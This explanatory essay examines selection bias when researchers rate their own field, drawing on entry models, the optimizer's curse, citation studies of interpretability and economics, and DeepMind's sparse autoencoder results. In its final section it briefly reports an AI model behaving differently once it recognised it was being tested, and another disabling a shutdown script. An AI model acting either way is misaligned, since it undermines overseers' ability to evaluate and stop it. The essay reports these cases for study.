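# Selection bias when researchers judge the value of their own field

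## How people inside a field can come to overrate it

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases someone looks at differ systematically from the cases they want to learn about. Judgements about research are prone to it because researchers choose their fields. People who think a line of work is promising are more likely to take it up, and those who take it up write most of the papers, reviews and forecasts from which everyone else learns what the work is worth. So if nearly every specialist in a subject thinks highly of it, that is weaker evidence of its value than it seems. It is hard to say how much weaker, since specialists also know things that other people don't.

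Here, an agenda is a line of research with a shared aim and shared methods. Insiders work on the agenda being judged and outsiders don't, but outsiders aren't automatically neutral, since they may work on a rival agenda and want the same money. Self-selection is people's tendency to enter or stay in a field because they already rate it highly. AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has several agendas whose worth is disputed. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside an AI model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what ideal reasoning and goal-directed agents are, which its practitioners hope will help make advanced AI safe.

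Arguments about the value of a research agenda often conflate three questions: whether the work is good, whether it is useful, and whether it is more useful than the alternatives. In interpretability, for example, a team might describe a mechanism inside a model correctly and carefully. That would be good work even if no engineer ever used it to make a model safer. Even if engineers did, the team might have improved safety more by spending the same two years on something else. Insiders are usually the best judges of whether the work is good, but they lose much of that advantage when comparing it with the alternatives, because hardly anyone has worked on all of them. Weinberg (1964), in *Criteria for scientific choice*, expected governments to face this difficulty as science outgrew its budgets, because they would have to choose among "different, often incommensurable, fields of science",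 such as high-energy physics and oceanography.

### Four routes to a rosy picture

Most simply, a field tends to attract people who already think highly of it. Van Wesep (2016) argues in *The Quality of Expertise* that anyone who consults experts should expect them to be biased, since choosing to research a question implies believing that the research will be fruitful. Even if people estimate the likely impact of their work correctly on average, those who go ahead will mostly be those who overestimated it. Philosophy of religion is an example from outside the sciences. De Cruz (2018) notes in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* that the field has a higher proportion of theists than other branches of philosophy, and cites experiments in which theists in the field favored arguments for God's existence and atheists favored arguments against it. If many philosophers of religion had made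 up their minds before they entered the field, the proportion who believe in God is poor evidence about whether God exists.

Researchers who lose faith in an agenda tend to move to another one, so later polls of insiders miss them. Those who stay have a lot invested: Li (2013), in a draft of *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a study of grant review, points out that scientists choose the areas they prefer and then invest heavily in them, from graduate study to setting up laboratories. They may also stay after setbacks. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, shows that even rational people, if they start from different beliefs, tend to attribute failure to outside causes and success to their own choice of action. A researcher may therefore blame a failed project on bad luck and see no reason to leave.

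Some people are also more willing than others to write about their views. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and who each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a reader who collects predictions from the books will find only early dates. The effect looked modest in real data. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* very roughly estimates that the median date was less than a decade earlier in public statements than in surveys.

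Finally, the choice of which results or projects to assess can introduce bias. The same page describes a dataset of AI predictions that covers a public bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Its compilers recorded Ray Kurzweil's prediction that one would, but left out Mitchell Kapor's prediction that none would. Research can be filtered in much the same way. If a funder asks a field for its best work, or reads only what was published, the failures are left out, and even a fair judge of the rest will overrate the agenda. None of the biases in this section requires anyone to be dishonest or even careless.

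### What insiders know

A good alternative explanation for insiders' enthusiasm is that they joined because the evidence for the agenda was good, and have since learned more about it than anyone else. If so, outsiders who rate the agenda lower are mistaken.

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that scientists reviewing grant applications favoured work related to their own but also judged its quality more accurately. Li studied the committees of working scientists that score applications for research money at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work. She measured an application's quality by the citations that the resulting publications later earned, which she could also do for many rejected applications because researchers often publish the work anyway. In Li's earlier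 draft, each additional close reviewer among a committee's permanent members, for a given total number of close reviewers, raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, regardless of the application's merit. Improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation would have had about the same effect. However, the benefit of close reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their favouritism. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports an estimate that excluding them would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

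This evidence supports insiders, but on a narrower question than the one usually in dispute. The close reviewers could tell which applications within their area were strong, but they misjudged how much the area as a whole deserved. Li quotes one NIH reviewer on the temptation: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". A funder choosing between interpretability and agent foundations has to compare whole areas, which is the judgement the bias distorts, so insiders' knowledge of individual applications helps rather less. Citations may also be a flawed measure of quality. They come largely from people in the same area, so a taste that reviewers share with their colleagues could be mistaken for quality.

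### A model of entry

Self-selection alone could make a field too optimistic, even if insiders knew no more than anyone else. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* notes that even "unbiased but noisy forecasters" will produce an optimistic field if only the most optimistic of them enter it. A small model shows how large this effect could be.

Suppose an agenda has a true value V. Each person who considers it sees V plus some random error of their own, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Nobody is biased, since the errors cancel out over the whole population. A person joins if their estimate exceeds a threshold c, which stands for whatever else they could be doing. A joiner must therefore have drawn an error larger than c − V, and the average estimate among joiners is

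V + σλ((c − V)/σ), where λ(z) = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)).

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ is the proportion of the curve lying below z. Their combination λ(z) is the average of a standard normal draw, given that the draw came out above z. With σ = 1 and c = 1 the model gives these results:

| True value V | Share who join | Insiders' average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
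| −1 | 2% | 1.37 | 2.37 |
| 0 | 16% | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.29 | 0.29 |

Between the rows for V = 0 and V = 1, the insiders' average opinion rises by only 0.27, while the share of people who join triples. Insiders therefore have similar opinions of a worthless agenda and a decent one. They overestimate the worst agendas most, because only people with very large errors would join them. Outsiders err in the other direction, putting V at −0.29 on average when it is 0. Their average error is smaller than the insiders' because there are so many more of them, and the average over everybody is exactly V.

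Counting insiders instead of relying on their opinions works only if the threshold for joining stays fixed. If good salaries or fashion lower the threshold for a worthless agenda from 1 to 0, half of those who consider it will join, the same share as would join an agenda worth 1 at the old threshold.

The model leaves out a lot. Insiders learn more after they enter, and this should pull their estimates towards V, which is the rival explanation's central claim. If word spreads that an agenda is worthless, most people may leave it, and few enthusiasts will remain. But if people decide whether to leave based on further noisy impressions, the departures again select for optimism. Some insiders also know that they are a selected group and lower their own estimates to allow for it.

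### The best-looking of several agendas

In the entry model, many people judge the same agenda, but a similar error arises when one person compares several agendas. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. If a graduate student compares three agendas that are all worth zero, and judges each with an independent error of standard deviation 1, the best-looking one will seem to be worth 0.85 on average. If she compares ten such agendas, that average rises to 1.54.

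Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that when estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate has, on average, an estimate at least as high as its true value. We can call this option the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best option. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. The pick's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the best option's estimate minus the best option's true value. That second difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the first averages at least zero.

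Real differences between the options weaken the curse without removing it. If the three agendas are truly worth −1, 0 and 1, the student picks the right one 73% of the time, and her expected disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original paper's figure of 0.22, which came from an error in their simulation. Errors common to all the options also weaken the curse. If the student expects advanced AI sooner than it will arrive, and this inflates her estimate of every safety agenda equally, choosing among them doesn't further inflate her estimate of the one she picks.

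None of this makes her choice a mistake. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the problem is the estimate of value that comes with the choice. She may be right to join the agenda that looks best but wrong to tell a funder that it is worth as much as she thought when she chose it.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimate as uncertain and use Bayes' rule to combine it with a prior view of what such options are usually worth, which pulls high estimates down. As *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* points out, this requires some idea of how uncertain the estimates are and how much the true values vary. Ben-Haim objects by asking where those probabilities come from. The objection is strong for research agendas, whose true values almost nobody ever observes. The remedy also doesn't correct every case. If agendas' true values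 in the entry model vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, as widely as people's errors do, an insider who knows this should halve her raw estimate. Halving removes the overestimate on average over many agendas, but the insiders of an agenda worth 0 will still put it at 0.76 on average, and the insiders of one worth 1 will put it at 0.90.

### Optimists about AI

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies the entry argument to AI researchers. "Optimism" in this debate means expecting human-level AI soon, whether or not one looks forward to it. The article argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and that those who think human-level machines are near are even more likely to go into artificial general intelligence (AGI), the subfield that aims to build such machines directly. Most public forecasts come from these two groups, so the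 forecasts should be too early, perhaps by decades.

The evidence was a set of public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. For statements made since 2000, the median predicted date for human-level AI was 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers, and 2101 among a miscellaneous group of people from neither field. That ordering fits the argument, but the samples are small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and 6 from the miscellaneous group.

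Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered three explanations for why AGI researchers predict earlier dates than other AI researchers. They might be overoptimistic about their own project, as people generally are. They might be close enough to the work to know something that others had not yet heard about. Or the subfield might attract people who already expect AI early, and Grace found it hard to imagine that this explained none of the gap. She then considered whether the distribution of predictions could distinguish between these explanations. Overoptimism might shorten all the predicted waiting times by some fraction, self-selection might reproduce the early end of the other researchers' range, and better knowledge might narrow the range. But all three would produce similar graphs, and all roughly fitted the data.

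AI has since advanced so fast that 2033 looks like a better guess than 2051. A reader in 2015 who pushed the AGI researchers' date back two decades to allow for selection would probably have made the forecast worse. That doesn't refute the argument, since a field that attracts optimists can also turn out to be right. Self-selection is a reason to give insiders' testimony less weight, but it isn't evidence for the opposite of what they say.

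### Telling bias from knowledge

Grace's graphs couldn't settle the question because insiders would be more enthusiastic than outsiders whether the cause was bias or knowledge. Telling the two apart requires looking at cases where they would lead to different results.

If insiders' studies of a method report better results than outsiders' studies do, loose study design could be the reason. The person scoring the results might know which cases got the favoured method, or the method might be compared only with weak alternatives. The gap should shrink as designs improve if it comes from bias, but not if it comes from insiders' better knowledge of the method. Psychotherapy researchers have long debated this under the name "researcher allegiance", a researcher's prior attachment to one of the treatments being tested. Even a gap that persists isn't conclusive, because insiders may just be more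 skilful with their own method, in which case it will do less well when others use it.

It also helps to check whether the gap persists when outcomes are fixed in advance. An insider who understands the agenda better than other people should be able to predict a result it will achieve, while one who is merely hopeful does better if she can see the results before deciding which of them count as success. Preregistration prevents this by publicly fixing a study's outcome measure and analysis before anyone knows the results. But it still matters a good deal who picks the outcome, because an enthusiast can preregister a test that her method is very unlikely to fail.

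The remaining sign is whether insiders publish their failures. If they do, outsiders can interpret the published successes much more easily, because they can also see the projects that failed. This can't show that the field avoided self-selection, since people who joined out of enthusiasm can still be frank about what failed. But when a researcher reports that her own method lost to a cheaper one, neither her interest nor her prior opinion can explain the report.

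## Who writes about a field and who cites it

Instead of relying on insiders' opinions of a field, one can count how much of the writing about it comes from insiders and how often outsiders cite its work. Both counts are fairly easy to make, but they depend on who is considered an insider, which researchers have defined in very different ways.

### Where AI safety research appears

AI safety researchers publish much of their work without first sending it to outside reviewers. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, attributes this largely to speed. Machine-learning researchers of every kind post papers to preprint servers before review, and some safety researchers publish mainly on LessWrong, a web forum. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits authors who have earned the trust of existing members. Working on alignment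 professionally isn't enough to qualify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers far too long given how fast AI moves. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, has listed reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for avoiding academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

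AI companies do a growing share of safety research, and they control what their employees publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release. The employee said their comments were mostly about appearances, and that the process affected which projects people were willing to take on. According to a former OpenAI researcher, claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. A filter like this would distort the published record even if every researcher at the company were neutral about the value of the work.

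Outside the companies, much of the money comes from donors connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that took up AI risk early. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and the article's publication. As the article discloses, Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published this criticism of the field's insularity. Money can also bring in people who never thought especially highly of an agenda. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described why academics in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, were taking up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings. They wrote, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." As in the entry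 model, such newcomers make a field's growth weaker evidence of its promise.

Transformer relied mostly on interviews. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which argues that safety research ignores harm to Black people, used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Nearly all of them appeared at general machine-learning and NLP conferences, which AI safety insiders don't run. So a substantial and growing part of the field does go through peer review, though conferences try to find reviewers who know the topic, and some of those will be insiders.

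Of the 2,182 safety papers at these conferences, 761 were on interpretability and 37 on agent foundations. A combined total of only 28 dealt with scheming and deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or "control", which means keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. Silva takes this to mean that the catastrophic risks behind the field's public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. Silva may be right, but the counts are weak evidence of how much work on these risks exists. Apollo Research, which studies scheming, is one of the groups whose leaders find conferences too slow. Conference counts also can't show what share of safety research skips outside review, because they leave out the forums and company websites where the rest appears.

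### Co-authors across a divide

Outsiders can also influence a field by writing papers with insiders. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often this happens between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of present harms such as discrimination by automated systems. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper safety, ethics or mixed based on its keywords, and each author based on their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Safety researchers did 73.5% of their collaborating with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers did 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. If the same authors had paired up at random,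 about half of collaborations would have stayed within one field.

The divide is real, but 83.1% probably overstates it. The three percentages agree if the count excludes every collaboration involving an author with a mixed record, and such authors make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two communities, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration is unrelated to the divide.

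Their "safety" category also includes work on making ordinary models robust and explainable. Silva, whose definition centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, classed such work separately. Omitting preprints, forums and company reports may bias the result the other way, since authors who avoid conferences may be more insular than those who attend. Ethics researchers are outsiders to safety research, but they also have a stake in how it is judged, because many of them argue that worry about human extinction diverts money and attention from present harms. The low rate of co-authorship means that few safety papers have a co-author from the community most inclined to question their premises, but for these reasons it doesn't establish the value of safety research.

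### Who uses interpretability research

Critics often complain that interpretability research has little effect on how people build language models. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested this complaint in *From Insights to Actions* with a citation count, a survey and a reading of influential papers. They study interpretability themselves, and one of them, Mor Geva, was the lead author of one of the influential papers they discuss. They defined "interpretability and analysis" as any research that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work inside, which is considerably broader than what AI safety researchers usually mean by interpretability.

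For the citation count, they took every paper published at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, from 2018 to 2023, and added all the papers that these cited or that cited them. This gave a graph of 185,384 papers. They counted a paper as outside interpretability if it was submitted to another conference track, even if interpretability researchers had written it. A track is the subject heading under which authors submit a paper, such as machine translation or dialogue.

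Most papers in the graph came from other venues and had no track, so Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to predict one from the title and abstract. When they checked it against papers they had labelled by hand, every paper it classified as interpretability was correct, but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers. They describe their positive results as conservative for this reason. But the missed papers make more of the field's citations appear to come from outside it, because an interpretability paper that the classifier misses is counted as an outside paper when it cites interpretability work.

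The citations between ACL and EMNLP papers avoid this problem, since their tracks were known. Interpretability papers received 2,283 of these citations, of which 846 (37.1%) came from other interpretability papers and the rest from other tracks. Only about 7% of the papers with a known track were on interpretability, so interpretability papers cited their own subject far more than chance would predict, but this tendency was about average among the tracks. Other tracks varied widely in how often they cited interpretability papers, which accounted for 11.2% of the references in the track on large language models and 1.3% of those in sentiment analysis.

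The survey ran from March to June 2024 and drew 138 responses, 61% of them from people who didn't work on interpretability. All but five respondents called interpretability research important. Most agreed that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without its findings, but not impossible. Interpretability researchers rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did, the opposite of what one would expect from self-selection. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the work better, or may judge it by the average paper while outsiders read only the famous ones.

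The outsiders in the sample may also have been as self-selected as the insiders. The researchers advertised through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, and an outsider who volunteers twelve minutes for a survey about interpretability probably likes the field more than most outsiders do. One respondent objected that the researchers asked whether interpretability was useful at all, when they should have asked whether it was the best use of limited time and money.

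Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 556 papers to see whether interpretability research had changed what others build. Most of these, 456, were papers outside interpretability that the search engine Semantic Scholar had automatically labeled as strongly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over 33% of them proposed new methods, for example for reducing bias in models. Interpretability research therefore does sometimes lead to new methods, but the sample can't show how often, because its papers were picked for strong influence.

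The 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, many of which introduced widely used models, methods and datasets, were a harder test of the field's influence. Semantic Scholar labeled 22 of them as strongly influenced by at least one interpretability paper, but not the other 28. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work in NLP cites interpretability but is not driven by it. Because they work in the field themselves, that conclusion deserves more weight than the high approval ratings in their survey.

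The study is already old for this field. Its conference papers end in 2023, so it includes little or nothing on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into meaningful features and became popular around the end of that year. It also leaves out papers from the big machine-learning conferences and the forum posts and company blogs where a lot of mechanistic interpretability work appears. Interpretability is the largest topic in safety research in Silva's figures, which run to 2025, but those figures count published papers and don't measure how much the papers are used.

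### Economists count their outside readers

Economists have had a similar argument about themselves. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics accused them of failing to see it coming and of writing for one another and for the finance industry. In *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2020) responded by measuring extramural citations, which are citations of a field's work by papers from other fields. They looked outside economics because, as Angrist and colleagues wrote in an earlier working paper (2017), a discipline's practitioners "may provide a biased view" of its value.

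They used citations made between 1970 and 2015 by journals in sixteen other disciplines, from sociology to physics. Each discipline was a set of journals built around one or two flagships, such as the *American Sociological Review*. The influence of economics on a discipline in a given year was

S = Σ wⱼsⱼ,

where sⱼ is the share of journal j's citations that go to economics journals and wⱼ is the journal's weight. The weights add up to one and are proportional to how often the flagship cites each journal, so obscure journals matter little. If a discipline had two journals with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and these gave economics 5% and 20% of their citations, S would be 8%.

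Some disciplines cite outsiders of all kinds more than others do. Angrist and colleagues therefore compared citations to economics and the other social sciences within each discipline, asking for example whether political scientists cite economists more often than they cite sociologists. Economics was the most cited social science in seven of the sixteen disciplines and tied for first in two more. Psychology was cited more than economics in marketing, management, medicine and several other fields.

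Citations to economics also rose in many fields. Its share of citations in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations efficiently, roughly doubled from the late 1990s to about 13%. Its share in psychology more than doubled from the early 2000s, to a little over 1%, but its share in finance fell from over 40% in the 1970s to just under 30%. Economists were more insular than sociologists and political scientists, in that they cited other social sciences less, but since about 1990 they had been less insular than psychologists.

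Angrist and colleagues used machine learning to sort about 140,000 economics papers into theory, empirical work and econometrics, which develops statistical methods for economists. By 2015, nearly 70% of citations to economics from other social sciences went to empirical papers. Economists had also shifted towards citing empirical work, but that could have been a fashion, and empirical papers tend to cite one another anyway. Among papers from the same field and journal, empirical ones received fewer outside citations each than theoretical ones in the early 1980s and more by the late 1990s, so outsiders weren't citing more empirical work only because there was more of it.

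Angrist had a stake in this finding too, because he and Jörn-Steffen Pischke had argued in 2010 that better research designs had made empirical economics more credible. The timing fits that explanation, but the growing interest in economics among computer scientists and operations researchers over the same period fits it less well, because they were mainly interested in theory.

As with interpretability, the result depends on what counts as "outside." Finance and accounting partly grew out of economics, so citations from finance journals won't do much to reassure a critic who suspects economists of writing for sympathetic readers. The measure also doesn't adjust for the size of the cited discipline, which favors fields that publish a lot. And because it covers only journals, it doesn't measure what historians and other scholars who write mainly books think of economics.

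### What an outside citation proves

The working paper by Angrist and colleagues ends by claiming that economic scholarship "has never been more exciting or useful than it is today". They had good evidence that more outsiders were citing it, but an increase in citations doesn't show that it had become more useful.

Angrist and colleagues make a reasonable case for trusting citations from outside a field more than those from inside it. An economist may cite another economist because a topic is fashionable or, in the words of their published article, from a felt "need to pay homage to leading scholars and potential referees". A sociologist has less reason to cite an economist on either ground. Inside citations also rise automatically when a field publishes more on a topic, whether or not anyone outside the field cares about it.

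But a paper from any field may cite work that barely influenced it. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors from many fields how much particular references had influenced the research choices in their papers. The authors rated the influence of 54% of the 17,154 references as "minor" or "very minor". "Very minor" meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference, and "minor" meant something like an extra sentence in the discussion. If the same proportion held for the 1,437 outside citations to interpretability at ACL and EMNLP, about 660 would reflect more than a minor influence on the citing paper. The real proportion could be higher or lower, because the survey covered references both within and across fields.

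The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose from 6.2% if the cited paper had one citation to 15.6% if it had a thousand. So a research agenda with a few very highly cited papers has probably influenced other people's work more than one with the same number of citations spread over many papers.

In an experiment within the survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed some respondents, chosen at random, how often a reference had been cited before asking them to rate its quality. Seeing the count lowered the ratings of papers in the less-cited half of their field. Insiders who cite one another heavily could therefore keep outsiders from rating their papers lower, so outsiders' opinions may be less independent of insiders' opinions than they look.

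Citations can also understate a field's influence. In the interpretability survey, 65% of outsiders said the research had changed their picture of what models can and can't do. A change like that may affect someone's work for years without leading them to cite the research.

Even when a citation reflects a major influence, it doesn't show that the citing work would have been worse without that influence. The author might have found a similar idea elsewhere or done a better project instead. Influence can also be harmful. People who blame economists for giving financiers bad ideas would expect finance journals to cite economics heavily, so the 30% share doesn't count against their view.

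Mosbach and colleagues asked their respondents what would have happened without interpretability. "Slower, but not impossible" is a sensible answer, but it is a guess about a history that nobody observed. Comparing how well an interpretability method performs against whatever engineers would otherwise have used for the same job would give better evidence.

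## Sparse autoencoders, judged by the people who built them

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this kind of comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool it had spent much of 2024 trying to improve. In March 2025 the team reported that SAEs had performed worse than a method that needs much less compute, and in December it gave up the larger goal that SAEs were supposed to serve. So some of the best evidence that SAEs didn't work very well came from people who wanted them to work. But the evidence came after the team had already put in a lot of work, and the team recommended new projects for interpretability researchers without suggesting that there should be fewer of them.

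### How an SAE works

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, which it updates at every layer. Interpretability researchers first tried to understand networks by studying individual neurons, the units that each compute a single number. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, in a model that classifies images, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can read them, which is what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to do.

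An SAE is a second, much smaller network. Researchers run text through the language model, record its activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rewrite them. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns the activations x into a longer list f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Training sets the numbers in W and b, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. Researchers call the entries of f latents, and a latent is active on a word if its entry is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up fixed directions d, one per latent, in proportion to how active each latent is:

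x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here c is a constant that training also sets. The aim of training is to make the following as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is zero if the SAE rebuilds the activations exactly. The second is a penalty for using many latents at once, and λ sets its strength. Some designs instead cap the number of active latents. DeepMind trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents for 3,584 activations, and only a small fraction of the latents were active on any one word. Researchers hope that giving each concept its own latent will be the way to rebuild the activations with the fewest active latents.

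The formula doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers work out what a latent represents after training. They read the texts on which it is most active, or have another language model read them. One latent in DeepMind's experiments turned out to respond to question marks.

### Scores that were easy to improve

Researchers first compared SAEs on the two quantities in the formula. A new design counted as progress if it had a lower reconstruction error with the same number of active latents, or the same error with fewer. Researchers can compute these scores without deciding what any latent means, which makes them convenient but limits what they can show.

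Zero error would mean the SAE had lost nothing, but no SAE comes close. The DeepMind team later admitted that it had never known what a low but non-zero error implied about an SAE's capabilities. An SAE might rebuild nearly all the activations and still drop the small part that an engineer needs.

The sparsity score has a subtler problem, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described in their March 2025 write-up of the DeepMind team's results. The score depends only on how many latents are active on average. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents, of which 20 are active on a typical word. Each latent might be active on 2% of words, which would suit specific concepts. Or ten latents might be active on every word and the other 990 on about 1% each. The score is the same in both cases, although a latent that is always active can hardly stand for anything specific. Smith and colleagues found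 that two popular designs did produce very active latents, many with no clear meaning. When they changed the penalty to discourage these latents, reconstruction got slightly worse, so the change was a small step backwards by the usual scores. But the latents, weighted by how often they were active, were at least as easy to interpret as before.

Rewarding sparsity can also distort the concepts that latents represent. If one latent stands for dogs and another for poodles, both should be active on the word "poodle". But the sparsity penalty is lower if the poodle latent's direction also includes what the dog latent would have added, because the dog latent can then stay off. The dog latent ends up representing all dogs except poodles. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it can make a sparser SAE more misleading.

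### Losing to a linear probe

Smith and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on detecting whether a prompt asks a model for help with something harmful, a task that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability. They used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and compared SAEs with a linear probe. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Its weights come from labelled examples, and it takes very little compute to train and run.

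The team had reason to expect SAEs to do well. A linear probe can use every activation, so it may fit coincidences in its training data. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents has fewer chances to do this, and should work better on unfamiliar prompts. To test this, the team trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts and tried them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of these contained jailbreaks (wording designed to trick a model into complying) that hadn't appeared in training. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

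The linear probe was almost perfect. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, was 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training data. Classifiers that used about 20 latents could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind. But they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

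Part of the trouble was that the SAEs had lost information. When the team trained linear probes on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have hidden most of this drop.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. By inspecting SAE latents, the team had noticed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. Fixing the data helped the linear probe too, though the team thought they could probably have found the flaw without SAEs. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their original prediction. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE might do worse than the linear probe. The experiment is better evidence about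 whether SAEs help with detection than about whether they find real concepts.

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result wouldn't have changed their plans by itself. But other groups had also got mostly negative results when they tried SAEs for classification, for making models forget dangerous knowledge, and for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding to its activations. Anthropic researchers, though, had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse, and SAEs were good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for. Smith's team cut back basic research on SAEs, kept them as a tool, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

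*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a LessWrong post by one of those other groups, describes how the group's negative results came about. SAEs kept looking better at first, but the advantage kept disappearing once the group worked hard on the ordinary method. "This was discouraging because we really wanted SAEs to win!" they wrote. They also concluded that reconstruction error, which newer designs had improved, might be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. A less persistent team could have published the first promising comparison in good faith. Readers of any favourable SAE result therefore need to know how much effort went into the alternative, and papers rarely make that easy to judge.

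### The turn to pragmatism

By July 2025, Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, had stopped expecting interpretability to reverse-engineer models completely, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him that month. In December the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had dropped complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It would instead choose problems that mattered for making advanced AI go well and use whatever method solved them.

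The team said it had made "significant tactical errors" in its SAE work, and that it would have progressed much faster if it had measured its work with proxy tasks instead of reconstruction and sparsity. A proxy task is a measurable task chosen because success would be evidence of progress on the real goal. The team explained that "it is easy to fool ourselves when doing research." It recommended limiting open-ended exploration, often to about two weeks, after which researchers should try to show that their insights make something possible.

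Both the post and Nanda's (2025) talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, include an example from Anthropic. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. This was useful and required looking inside the model, but SAEs hadn't beaten this simpler technique. In another case, DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, found that conflicting instructions had confused it, and stopped the behaviour by clarifying the prompt, without needing to look inside the model.

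The team also makes a version of the self-selection argument in the post. It expects curiosity-driven basic science to take up more of the field than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. It also thinks interpretability researchers, including its own members, are biased towards "fancy" techniques. This admission is unusually direct, but it concerns taste in methods, and the team didn't ask whether the same tastes had led people to overrate interpretability as a whole.

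### Foreseeable, or premature?

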